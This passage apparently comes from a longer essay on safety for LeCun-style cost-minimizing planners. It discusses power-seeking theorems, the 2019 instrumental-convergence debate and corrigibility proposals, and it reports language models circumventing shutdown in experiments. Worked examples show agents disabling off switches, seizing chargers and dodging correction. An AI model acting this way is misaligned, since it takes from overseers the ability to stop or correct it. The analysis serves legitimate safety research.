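Engineers can combine the two technologies by having a language model write the cost function. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), Wenhao Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn instructions into reward terms and weights, which a model-predictive controller then optimized. The system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% when the language model used ready-made skills instead. The same year, Wenlong Huang and colleagues introduced VoxPoser, which can follow an instruction to open a drawer while watching out for a vase. The warning about the vase is in effect a guardrail. The language model writes code that marks the space near the handle as desirable and the space near the vase as undesirable, and a planner finds a path.

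Such a cost fits LeCun's design well, because an engineer can read it before the robot moves and it stays fixed while the planner searches. But the code refers to quantities such as the distance between a hand and a vase, which come from a simulator or a separate program that locates objects. A JEPA's latent vector has no entry labelled "vase". And if the instruction is to keep care home residents happy, the language model can write a formula only for what the system can measure, so the cost has the same problem as the prosociality score.

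The language model could instead evaluate every predicted state, but it would need each state described in words. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed training separate networks to translate the world model's states into readable text. The language model would very probably reject the state of Byrnes's captives if the translation mentioned the straps and the heroin, but it might well approve the same state if the translation said, also accurately, that the residents were resting comfortably and thanking their carer. The guardrail would therefore depend on what the translation leaves out.

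Speed is another difficulty. The LeWM planner described earlier can simulate 9,000 five-step sequences, or 45,000 states, to make one plan. At a tenth of a second per state, judging them one after another would take 75 minutes. Designers could use the judge on only the few best plans, but then the guardrail would apply only after the search had narrowed the choice. They could also train a small, fast network to imitate the judge, but that would add another learned function that can be wrong.

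In May 2023, Roman Leventov, who took part in the same discussion, proposed aligning an agent of LeCun's type by training it on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model. The actor supplies examples of good behaviour, so nobody has to write a formula for it. This resembles the third method on LeCun's list, copying an expert. The agent could be expected to behave well only where the examples were a reliable guide.

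All of these hybrids weaken the contrast that LeCun draws between safety by design and safety by fine-tuning. A chatbot's willingness to give sensible moral judgements comes largely from fine-tuning, so the guardrail would make the same errors as the chatbot in unusual situations. LeCun told Thompson that a prompt is "a very weak specification" of an objective, because its effect depends entirely on how the model was trained. That also applies to a prompt used to check whether a plan is harmful. Text in the scene, such as a sign saying that the residents have all consented, could also mislead a judge that reads it.

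Optimization makes such errors worse. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimized a language model's answers against a learned score that stood in for a more trusted one. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimization the learned score kept rising while the more trusted one fell.

A language model is still a much better starting point than five questions about a camera frame. It can take account of consent, custom and context, none of which appears in the 2022 list of drives. It would probably be most useful before the agent runs, when it could suggest guardrails that the designers forgot and situations in which their costs give the wrong answer. People could then check the results and hard-wire them into the cost. The designers would still have to judge in advance what is acceptable, even in situations that neither they nor the language model had thought of.

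## Self-preservation and power-seeking in cost-minimizing planners

A cost function can give an agent reasons to act that nobody wrote into it, such as a reason to stay switched on. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether such reasons would lead a capable planner to protect itself and take resources from people. LeCun has been one of the most prominent researchers to doubt that they would.

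### From chess robots to planners

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. His example in the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if somebody turns it off, so plans that allow it to be turned off score very badly by its own measure. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the robot also has a reason to take them, regardless of who is harmed.

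Omohundro defined these drives as tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for guardrails, but he doubted that simple ones would work. If designers made a system averse to changing its own code, he expected it to build a separate program to make the changes. A guardrail cost has the same weakness whenever it penalizes one action but not another that leads to the same result.

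Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis and added conditions to it. Self-preservation is useful only to an agent whose goal extends into the future. Resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that has no easy way of getting them or that faces equally powerful rivals. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", since people have no drive to file tax returns even though filing them helps with most of what they want.

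Omohundro's argument applies more directly to LeCun's planner than to most AI systems. Omohundro had to argue that systems would come to behave as if they were maximizing a single explicit measure, whereas LeCun's planner has one from the start. Even without a survival instinct, the planner will protect its power supply if the world model predicts that doing so lowers later costs, the search finds such a plan, and the reduction is larger than the cost added by the protective actions.

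Critics have questioned whether the search would ever find a plan to prevent shutdown. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, and stopping someone from pulling the plug isn't one of those moves. This objection holds for chess programs and for a planner that pushes a block around a simulated table. But LeCun wants a single world model that covers everything the agent deals with, including people. Designers could keep the model narrow, but it would then lack the generality he wants.

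### The 2019 debate

In their September 2019 Scientific American essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. They suggested that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and so can serve whatever goals people set.

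The claim that AI would lack a survival instinct is a good response to the plot of *The Terminator*, but it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, in which a chess robot resists being switched off even though it has no such instinct. Other researchers raised this point when LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

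Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard AI textbook, described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose that failing to deliver the coffee has a cost of 10 and that the human intervenes 1% of the time. Leaving the human alone then has an average cost of 0.1, while pressing the button has a cost of zero. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred or desire for power.

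The calculation assumes a planner that accounts for the 1%. A planner built on LeWM, which predicts only one future, would probably assign no benefit to the button, but it would leave out small risks to people for the same reason.

LeCun's main reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. He compared doing so to building cars without brakes. He is right in the coffee example, since any guardrail cost above 0.1 for disabling a human keeps the robot away from the button.

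Russell replied that powerful systems already run on the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks. Russell took this as proof that the company had originally chosen the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed that companies correct such mistakes. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that commercial pressure would push companies to deploy systems before they were safe enough.

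Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan, because people might retaliate and an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The force field also illustrates Mallah's worry, because a guardrail against harming people wouldn't rule it out.

LeCun also said that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom had considered a similar case in 2012, in which an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32. If the coffee robot assigns a 0.1% probability to having gone to the wrong desk, a perfect check is worth up to 0.01 to it. A small penalty for using energy would end the checking, so LeCun's reply works for tasks with a clear end. It fits his own later design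 less well, because the agent in his 2022 paper has the ultimate goal of minimizing its intrinsic cost "over the long run", and keeping its battery charged is a task that never ends.

A further reply was that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would seek dominance. This may be true of animals, but a planner that minimizes a single sum of costs counts every unit saved equally, including those saved by grabbing a resource.

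If the safeguards failed, LeCun would rely on physical attack and on specialized AI systems built to neutralize dangerous ones. He claimed that the specialized system would win every time if it had similar computing resources. His only evidence was the general superiority of specialized machines. A defender also has to anticipate attacks that its designers may not have thought of.

At the end of his debate with Russell, LeCun listed points on which he thought they might agree. These were that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. They disagreed about the risk that somebody would build a very powerful system with a bad objective that people could not change. Three years later, LeCun proposed an intrinsic cost that could not be modified from outside, and this proposal makes that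 risk harder to dismiss.

Yann LeCun kept part of the objective trainable so that an agent's handlers could teach it to behave. In the 2019 discussion, Yoshua Bengio warned that learned critics in reinforcement learning tend to be biased, which is why researchers don't use them as the objective itself. In the 2022 architecture, the planner minimizes a cost that includes the critic's output.

Another reason LeCun wasn't worried in 2019 was that existing AI systems were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective, so they couldn't depart from what they had learned. That reason doesn't apply to the planner he proposed in 2022.

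Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio thought at the time that a solution was plausible but uncertain, and he has since turned to his goal-free Scientist AI.

### What the theorems prove

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, said both sides should instead have debated how likely seeking power is to be optimal, or how likely a system is to learn to do it, given an environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective.

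Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made that question precise for agents that always choose optimally and can see the full state of a world with finitely many states. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

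Here V\* is the highest total reward attainable from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the reward of every state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state expects an average reward of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it expects 2/3, and with three states it expects 3/4.

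Turner and colleagues prove that if one action leads to a copy of the options that another action offers, plus some extra ones, then most reward functions favour the first action or are indifferent. Here, "most" means that, across all the ways of reassigning any given reward function's rewards to the states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single option, so many environments in which people can shut an agent down meet the theorem's condition.

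*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting argument with the video game *Pac-Man*. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and in four of them the highest-valued ending requires Pac-Man to stay alive.

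They also show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as changing its settings can redirect it. If every setting that makes the agent choose death corresponds to n distinct settings that make it choose survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. An agent that always takes the same action doesn't satisfy this condition. LeCun's planner probably does in many environments, because people can redirect it by giving it a different goal image.

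In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli warn that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a system that aims at reward, because reward only adjusts the network during training. This qualification hardly applies to LeCun's planner, which explicitly searches for low costs each time it acts.

The theorems are based on counting objectives, though, and designers don't choose objectives at random. The condition also requires the redirected settings to be among those the designers allow. If every allowed objective puts a very high cost on seizing a charger, versions that move this cost to another outcome are excluded, and the theorem implies nothing about seizing chargers. This supports LeCun's view that a guardrail can remove the motive, but only for outcomes the guardrail covers.

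For example, suppose a robot can either accept its power ration or get more power in one of four ways: seizing a charger, hoarding batteries, diverting a neighbour's supply or misleading its owner about how much it needs. Across all the ways to assign five different costs to these five options, getting more power has the lowest cost in 80% of cases. If a guardrail forbids seizing the charger, one of the other three ways of getting more power has the lowest cost among the permitted options in 75% of cases.

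More power is not always better for an optimal agent. In a counterexample from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with a probability of 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with a probability of 2/3. The thesis describes seeking power as a possible "detour" because keeping more options open can take the agent out of its way.

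### Philosophical criticism

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices would tend to be rational for it. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more options later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

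A defender of Bostrom can reply that random desires are the wrong comparison. An agent with random desires might prefer a world in which it has no electricity, but people will build agents to deliver parcels, run laboratories and make money, and almost all such work needs electricity, time and equipment. This version of the argument is less general, but it covers the agents that companies will actually build. Designers also don't choose guardrails at random, so the reply is compatible with LeCun's answer.

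In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad, another philosopher, raised five challenges to the leading theorems. He has also distinguished the claims that power would help with most goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Each could be true without the next. The second follows fairly easily from the first for an explicit planner, which acts on whatever low-cost plan its search finds. The third needs much more support, because it depends on what the agent can do, what resistance it would meet and how far additional power would lower its costs, none of which the theorems estimate.

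### How far ahead the planner looks

Turner and colleagues' framework also shows why the planning horizon matters. If γ is zero, the agent considers only the reward of the next state. An action that leads to many later options is then no more likely to be best than one that leads to few, provided rewards have the same distribution in every state.

The motive can appear as a planner looks further ahead. Suppose a robot shares a charger with other machines. Seizing the charger adds 3 to the planner's cost now, for the effort and the conflict, and reduces it by 1 per step from step 5 onwards.

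| Planner | Saving within the horizon | Later saving estimated by the critic | Net gain from seizing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 6 steps ahead | 2 | None | −1 | Leaves the charger |
| Looks 10 steps ahead | 6 | None | 3 | Seizes it |
| Looks 6 steps ahead, with a critic for the next 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Seizes it |

Discounting future costs has a similar effect to limiting the planning horizon. If the planner looked ahead forever but multiplied each step's costs by another factor of γ, seizing the charger would lower the total discounted cost only if γ⁵ / (1 − γ) exceeded 3, which requires γ above about 0.85.

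The critic in the last row restores the motive that the short horizon removed. LeCun's formula could make that motive even stronger, because it adds the critic's forecast at every simulated step. If the critic accurately forecasts the intrinsic cost four steps later, the six-step plan saves 6 from the critic and 2 from the intrinsic cost. The formula counts the savings at steps 5 and 6 twice, so the net gain is 5, more than with a ten-step horizon and no critic.

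The critic first has to learn that having sole use of a charger leads to lower costs. A robot that has always shared a charger may have no examples of this in memory, but it will have plenty if its owner lends it one for a week.

A longer planning horizon also requires a larger guardrail penalty. To stop the robot from seizing the charger, the penalty has to exceed 3 when the planner looks 10 steps ahead, but 93 when it looks 100 ahead. A hard constraint avoids this problem if the robot can recognize every form of seizure.

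Looking further ahead can also make a planner safer. Suppose the owner punishes the theft at step 9 with a cost of 10 but lets the robot keep the charger. A planner that looks 8 steps ahead misses the punishment and seizes the charger for a gain of 1. One that looks 10 steps ahead foresees a net loss of 7 and leaves the charger alone. One that looks 20 steps ahead foresees a net gain of 3 despite the punishment and seizes it. Zador's point about retaliation therefore holds only if the agent foresees the retaliation and the later benefits don't outweigh it.

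The planners built so far with JEPA world models are poor tests of this argument. They plan only a short way ahead, in tasks such as pushing a block or following a road. Acquiring resources would hardly help them, so their failure to do so shows little about how a more general agent would behave.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

Designers could deliberately build a myopic planner, one that looks only a few steps ahead and has no critic. A factory arm that sorts parts would lose very little from this. But for harder tasks, the agent needs to be able to accept a loss now for a benefit later, and this same ability makes seizing the charger attractive. Even picking up a cup can require it. The single-level planner never managed to do so because the arm first had to move away from its goal.

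LeCun proposes hierarchical planning for long tasks, so a limit on the number of steps would do almost nothing to restrict how far ahead the system plans. Six steps at the lowest level might last a second, while six at an upper level could cover a trip to Paris. An effective limit would have to apply to the total time covered by all levels, but a limit short enough to rule out most schemes for gaining resources would also rule out planning the trip.

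A short planning horizon also fails to prevent power-seeking when gaining power adds little cost. If the other machines are away and seizing the charger has a cost of only 1, the six-step planner seizes it because doing so saves 2. A short horizon also leaves later harms, as well as later benefits, out of the planner's calculation.

People could do the long-range planning themselves and give the agent one short task at a time. This would probably remove much of its motive to preserve itself and seek power, although people's instructions could still lead it to collect resources if the overall plan required that. The system would also be only as farsighted as its supervisors, so it would be much less useful for research that they don't know how to plan.

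### Drives that supply the motive directly

LeCun's intrinsic cost includes drives that give the agent reasons to seek control even when it has no task. In Byrnes's post on the 2022 paper, an agent with a hunger drive realizes that people might not recharge it. It could sweet-talk them into recharging it, or find a way to recharge without permission. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to control anyone who might cause it, and a curious agent has a reason to stop depending on people for new experiences.

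These motives last longer than the coffee robot's, which end once it delivers the coffee. A robot with a hunger drive needs power for as long as it runs.

Designers could leave these drives out, which seems feasible for hunger in simple robots. Engineers can program a robot to return to its dock at 20% charge, as robot vacuum cleaners do, without a cost that rewards every way of staying charged. A limit on joint force could replace part of the pain drive, though the robot would be less able to find new ways of protecting itself.

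Curiosity is harder to remove. Byrnes thinks it may be essential for such an AI to work. LeWM learned without a curiosity drive, from recordings that researchers supplied, so not every world model needs one. But LeCun's agent is supposed to keep learning in places where nobody has made recordings, and something has to make it explore them. Designers could limit exploration to supervised sessions by setting the weight on curiosity to zero at other times.

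Byrnes also considers the reply that people have all three drives and can still be good employees, so developers should simply treat their AI systems well. He answers that people also have motives such as kindness and friendship. Someone without those motives may cooperate only while it benefits them, however well others treat them.

His strongest answer is that the problem doesn't depend on drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent designing a better solar cell benefits from more laboratory time, more materials and fewer interruptions. Removing those drives would leave its motive to seek these things in place, because the motive comes from the task. Designers could limit how much the agent gains from extra resources by giving the task a deadline and a fixed budget, but they would have to define spending broadly enough to include a favour from a colleague or an hour on somebody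 else's computer.

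## Shutting down and correcting an agent with a fixed objective

If an agent starts seizing chargers, or doing anything else its designers failed to rule out, its operators will want to stop it and correct its costs. The 2022 design deliberately makes that correction difficult. LeCun closes the intrinsic cost to "external modifications" to guard against tampering, which, taken literally, also prevents the owners from changing it.

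LeCun probably didn't mean that owners could never replace the module. He may have meant that they can replace it but the agent can't. But Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. It therefore matters whether the agent has a reason to get past these protections, or to stop its owners from replacing the module.

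The design allows operators to change the task cost between plans, since the configurator already does this for every new task. They can also change a guardrail, which means altering the intrinsic cost, or switch the agent off in the middle of a plan, which alters no cost but leaves the task unfinished. These interventions are easy if the agent doesn't resist, and most researchers on the subject ask whether a capable planner would act beforehand to prevent them.

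### What the planner pays to stay on

Suppose a robot's task has a cost of 10 while unfinished and 0 once done. The world model predicts a 20% chance that someone will switch the robot off first, so leaving the switch alone has an average cost of 2. Disabling the switch has an effort cost of 1 and removes the risk, so the planner disables it. The designers then add a guardrail cost of 1.5 for disabling the switch.

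| Chance of shutdown | Guardrail cost | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 2 | 1 | Disable |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Leave alone |
| 40% | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | Disable |

The guardrail works only while the predicted chance of shutdown is below 25%. People are most likely to reach for the switch when the robot is doing something alarming, so the guardrail is most likely to fail when it is most needed. A guardrail cost above 9 would work even if shutdown were certain, but only until the robot got a task with more at stake, which is a common problem with penalty weights.

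A planner that predicts only the most likely future ignores a 40% chance of shutdown and leaves the switch alone. If the chance is 60%, it treats shutdown as certain, compares 10 with 2.5, and disables the switch.

A hard constraint against disabling the off switch would still let the agent avoid shutdown in other ways, such as working where nobody can reach the switch or reassuring the operator. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object to penalties for this reason. A penalty on deception leaves the agent with an incentive to find ways of influencing its programmers that don't meet the definition of deception. They compare such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather remove the incentive than block each way of acting on it.

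Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a planner with explicit costs, so the evidence comes from language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so some of it was probably confusion about which instruction took priority. A planner with a written cost doesn't have that ambiguity, but if its cost is lower when it stays on, a clearer request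 won't change that.

### Making shutdown cost the same

Designers could change how the planner scores shutdown, but the right score is hard to choose. Suppose a robot expects to end a difficult job with a cost of 3. If shutdown has a cost of 10, the robot has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch, and if it has a cost of 0, the robot has a reason to press the switch itself or frighten somebody into pressing it. Only a cost of 3 is neutral, and that figure changes whenever the work goes better or worse than expected. Soares and colleagues prove that both incentives arise in a simple three-step model.

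*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an agent whose goal is to be shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would switch itself off and do no further harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. The later paper presents this problem as less serious than they did.

In *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), the overseer of an untrusted AI sits with a finger on a detonator. A very capable AI would simply take control of the detonator, so Armstrong considered an AI that didn't care whether the explosion happened. Soares and colleagues worked out a version of this idea. In terms of costs, let N be the ordinary cost and S a cost that makes the agent shut down properly once someone has pressed the button. If nobody presses it, the agent pays N. If somebody does, it pays S + f(a), where a is its earlier action and

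f(a) = average of N if nobody presses − average of S if somebody presses

The correction f gives the two cases the same cost on average, whatever the agent does first. In the switch example, leaving the switch alone now has a cost of 0 and disabling it has a cost of 1, however likely shutdown is. The agent still shuts down properly once the button is pressed, because f doesn't depend on what the agent does after that.

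The method fails because, until someone presses the shutdown button, the agent plans as if nobody ever will. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It wouldn't accept even the slightest delay to make the machines stop when it stops, because it gives no weight to futures in which someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues also require a corrigible agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and this agent has no reason to do so.

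The agent may also press its own button after bad luck. Suppose a job ends with a cost of 0 if a coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its average cost is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only after heads, so the average cost across futures without a button press falls to 0. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead do something destructive after tails to make people press it.

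Soares and colleagues thought a different style of reasoning might fix the coin problem, but considered the neglect of successors harder to fix. They also pointed out that someone has to define S. On the building site, stopping machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling what the agent has started might require parts of it to keep running for days.

### Learning from interruptions

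An agent that doesn't foresee shutdown can still learn to avoid it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for an outdoor trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers want the outdoor work done.

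Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, as if it had chosen to stop. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it ends up acting as if none would ever happen again. Whether this holds depends on a small detail of the learning rule. Both of the following rules estimate the value Q of an action from the reward r and the value of what comes next:

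Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)

Q-learning is safely interruptible because a forced stop doesn't change which next action is best. Sarsa learns from the stop itself and comes to avoid places where stops happen. A small change fixes this by making Sarsa update on the action it would have taken without the interruption.

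Orseau and Armstrong also proved the property for an idealized planner that can learn any deterministic computable environment, which answered the suspicion that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. The proof allows interruptions to fail at random so that the agent still explores enough. With the schedule they use, interruptions work about 86% of the time at step 1,000 and 93% at step one million. An agent that expects never to be interrupted won't prepare for interruptions. If people switch it off every night at 2 a.m., it won't put down what it is carrying beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

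### A reason to wait

In the off-switch game, introduced by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6 because the person would stop the action if it were harmful, so the robot benefits from a working switch.

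The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the action is good and believes that people judge wrongly a fifth of the time, acting is worth 9 and waiting 7.5. Ryan Carey's 2018 reply concerned errors in how designers set the robot up. Everitt and colleagues cite it for the point that a robot with a wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes may dismiss an instruction as uninformative, and so ignore people because of the mistake they were trying to correct.

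Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection, using the example of a machine that maximizes people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and would learn the answer from people, but it would still resist anyone who wanted it to stop drugging people.

The game also fits badly with LeCun's architecture because the intrinsic cost is a known, fixed function, so the agent has no uncertainty about its objective for a person to resolve. Designers could add a cost for ignoring what people want and have the world model infer what that is. The agent would then have a reason to listen to people, but most of its objective would come from a learned inference, and the hardwired cost was meant to avoid relying on one.

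### Comparing only plans of equal length

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proved in 2024 that agents satisfying six conditions will reliably prevent shutdown whenever they prefer what they expect from staying on to what they expect from being shut down. The conditions include having consistent preferences, planning backwards from later choices, and not caring about tampering with the shutdown button for its own sake. He proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, which ranks two futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both and so has no preference between being shut down sooner or later.

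A planner that minimizes a single number can't lack a preference in this way, because any two numbers can be compared. To get the same effect, it would have to compare plans separately for each possible shutdown time. In the switch example, the robot would then leave the switch alone, because disabling it adds 1 to the cost whether the robot stops early or runs to the end.

According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026 with deep reinforcement learning. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could delay the end of the game by stepping on a button. The researchers measured neutrality between game lengths as

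−Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent brings about a game of length l. With two possible lengths, the maximum is 1, when the agent chooses each half the time. The agents came close to the maximum while also collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality wastes opportunities. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, a neutral agent would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would take the long game and collect 100. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness only against the best result for the same game length, and they acknowledge that this differs from the everyday meaning. The loss matters most for long projects, where the motive to stay on is also strongest.

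He also doubts that the problem is as general as Thornley's theorem suggests, because a request to shut down is evidence that something is about to go badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people would take it into account. He compares this to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. This is a good reply for agents that already care about the relevant harm. But if operators want to stop a planner because its designers left out a guardrail, their request may improve its predictions without raising the cost its objective assigns to carrying on.

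### Putting obedience first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from the result that no single reward can satisfy all of the Soares requirements in every environment where the agent can shut itself off for a reward of zero, rewrite its reward to a high constant, or enter catastrophic states that the reward wrongly scores above zero. Nayebi replaces the single reward with five separate terms, which in order of priority cover waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

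The terms still add up to one number, but their weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can outweigh disobedience. This works only if the task's value has an upper limit. For a limit of 10, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 would satisfy Nayebi's conditions in the most favourable case. LeCun's cost module could use such weights if the task cost had a limit and the configurator couldn't change the weights.

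In the one-step version of the proof, the best policy always waits for approval when it can, which would make a robot very slow if it applied to every movement. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents, and shows that it degrades gradually when networks have to learn the terms. But with the weights above and a perfect planner, an error of 0.1 in the total score guarantees only that the probability of failure in one step is at most 93%. Wider gaps between the weights would improve the bound, but larger weights also magnify errors in the safety terms. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is learning those terms well enough. He also proves that an obedient agent can still do more harm than good, for example under a careless overseer.

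### Scoring the future by present costs

These proposals don't mention one advantage that LeCun's planner has over many reinforcement learning agents. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but someone has set the reward function to give points for rocks and deduct them for diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change them itself by stepping on certain tiles.

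An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will receive has an incentive to change the settings so that rocks and diamonds both give reward, then collect everything. An agent that scores simulated futures with its present reward function gains nothing by this, because changing the settings doesn't put any more rocks in the goal area. Everitt and colleagues trace this way of scoring futures to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. LeCun's planner works this way too, since it evaluates predicted states with its current intrinsic cost. It would therefore gain nothing by rewriting its costs to zero, which removes one of the incentives in Nayebi's impossibility result.

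But the agent might still stop others from changing its costs, depending on how it predicts its own later actions. Suppose the robot's cost is 1 per step, plus 10 if a rock remains undelivered. The short route takes 4 steps and passes an engineer who will switch the robot's goal to diamonds. A detour around the engineer takes 6.

| What the forecast assumes | Short route past the engineer | Detour | Choice |
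|---|---|---|---|
| The robot will go on delivering rocks | 4 | 6 | Short route |
| The engineer's change will make it fetch diamonds | 4 + 10 = 14 | 6 | Detour |

The costs and the world are the same in both rows. An agent that predicts the change has a reason to preserve its present objective, because its later self would otherwise pursue a different one. An agent that plans as if its present costs will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid or seek out the engineer. In the grid world, the agent that foresees correction avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the agent that ignores it passes the user and then gathers diamonds, as intended.

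For Everitt and colleagues, which kind of agent is better depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its objective from accidents or that the user can change it. LeCun's demand for immutability raises the same choice. An agent that ignores coming changes won't resist them, whether they come from its owners or from a thief who wants to delete its guardrails.

The result also needs conditions that designers could easily break. The cost function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, as they could with the open models LeCun favours, the agent might have a reason to change it to look trustworthy. The costs must also depend on the state of the world and not on what the cost function will be later. A designer who added a penalty for "having altered guardrails" would violate this condition and give the agent a reason to stop its owners,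 as well as thieves, from altering its guardrails.

### When the world model predicts its own correction

In its basic form, LeCun's planner does not account for future changes to its costs. It forecasts the result of carrying out the whole planned sequence, although the agent will plan again after the first step, possibly with new costs. The model takes each action as an input, so it never has to predict which costs will be used to choose that action. This point in LeCun's favour is inferred from the design, and nobody appears to have tested it.

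Learning could undo this protection in several places. Shutdown is the simplest case, because a robot without power can't carry out commands. If the training recordings include shutdowns, the model can learn that commands stop working once an operator uses the switch, and the planner will treat the operator as an obstacle to get past in time. Engineers could delete those recordings, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes is likely to introduce another bias. In the warehouse example, it would leave the robot with almost no experience of rain.

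In a hierarchical planner, the lower levels carry out an abstract action such as "deliver the rocks" under whatever costs they have at the time. If past visits to the engineer ended with diamonds in the goal area, an upper-level model trained on those episodes would predict that another visit would end the same way. The planner would then take the detour, although no one had programmed it to protect its goal.

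The critic may be the most exposed part, because it learns from the costs that followed each state, much as Sarsa learns from the action the agent actually took next. If engineers have often arrived with stricter guardrails that led to higher costs, the critic will give a worse score to states with an engineer nearby. Everitt and colleagues note that some versions of Sarsa may naturally account for coming changes, while methods like Q-learning may ignore them.

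So a better world model could make the agent harder to correct. Designers could keep information about updates out of the model, but then the agent couldn't prepare for them.

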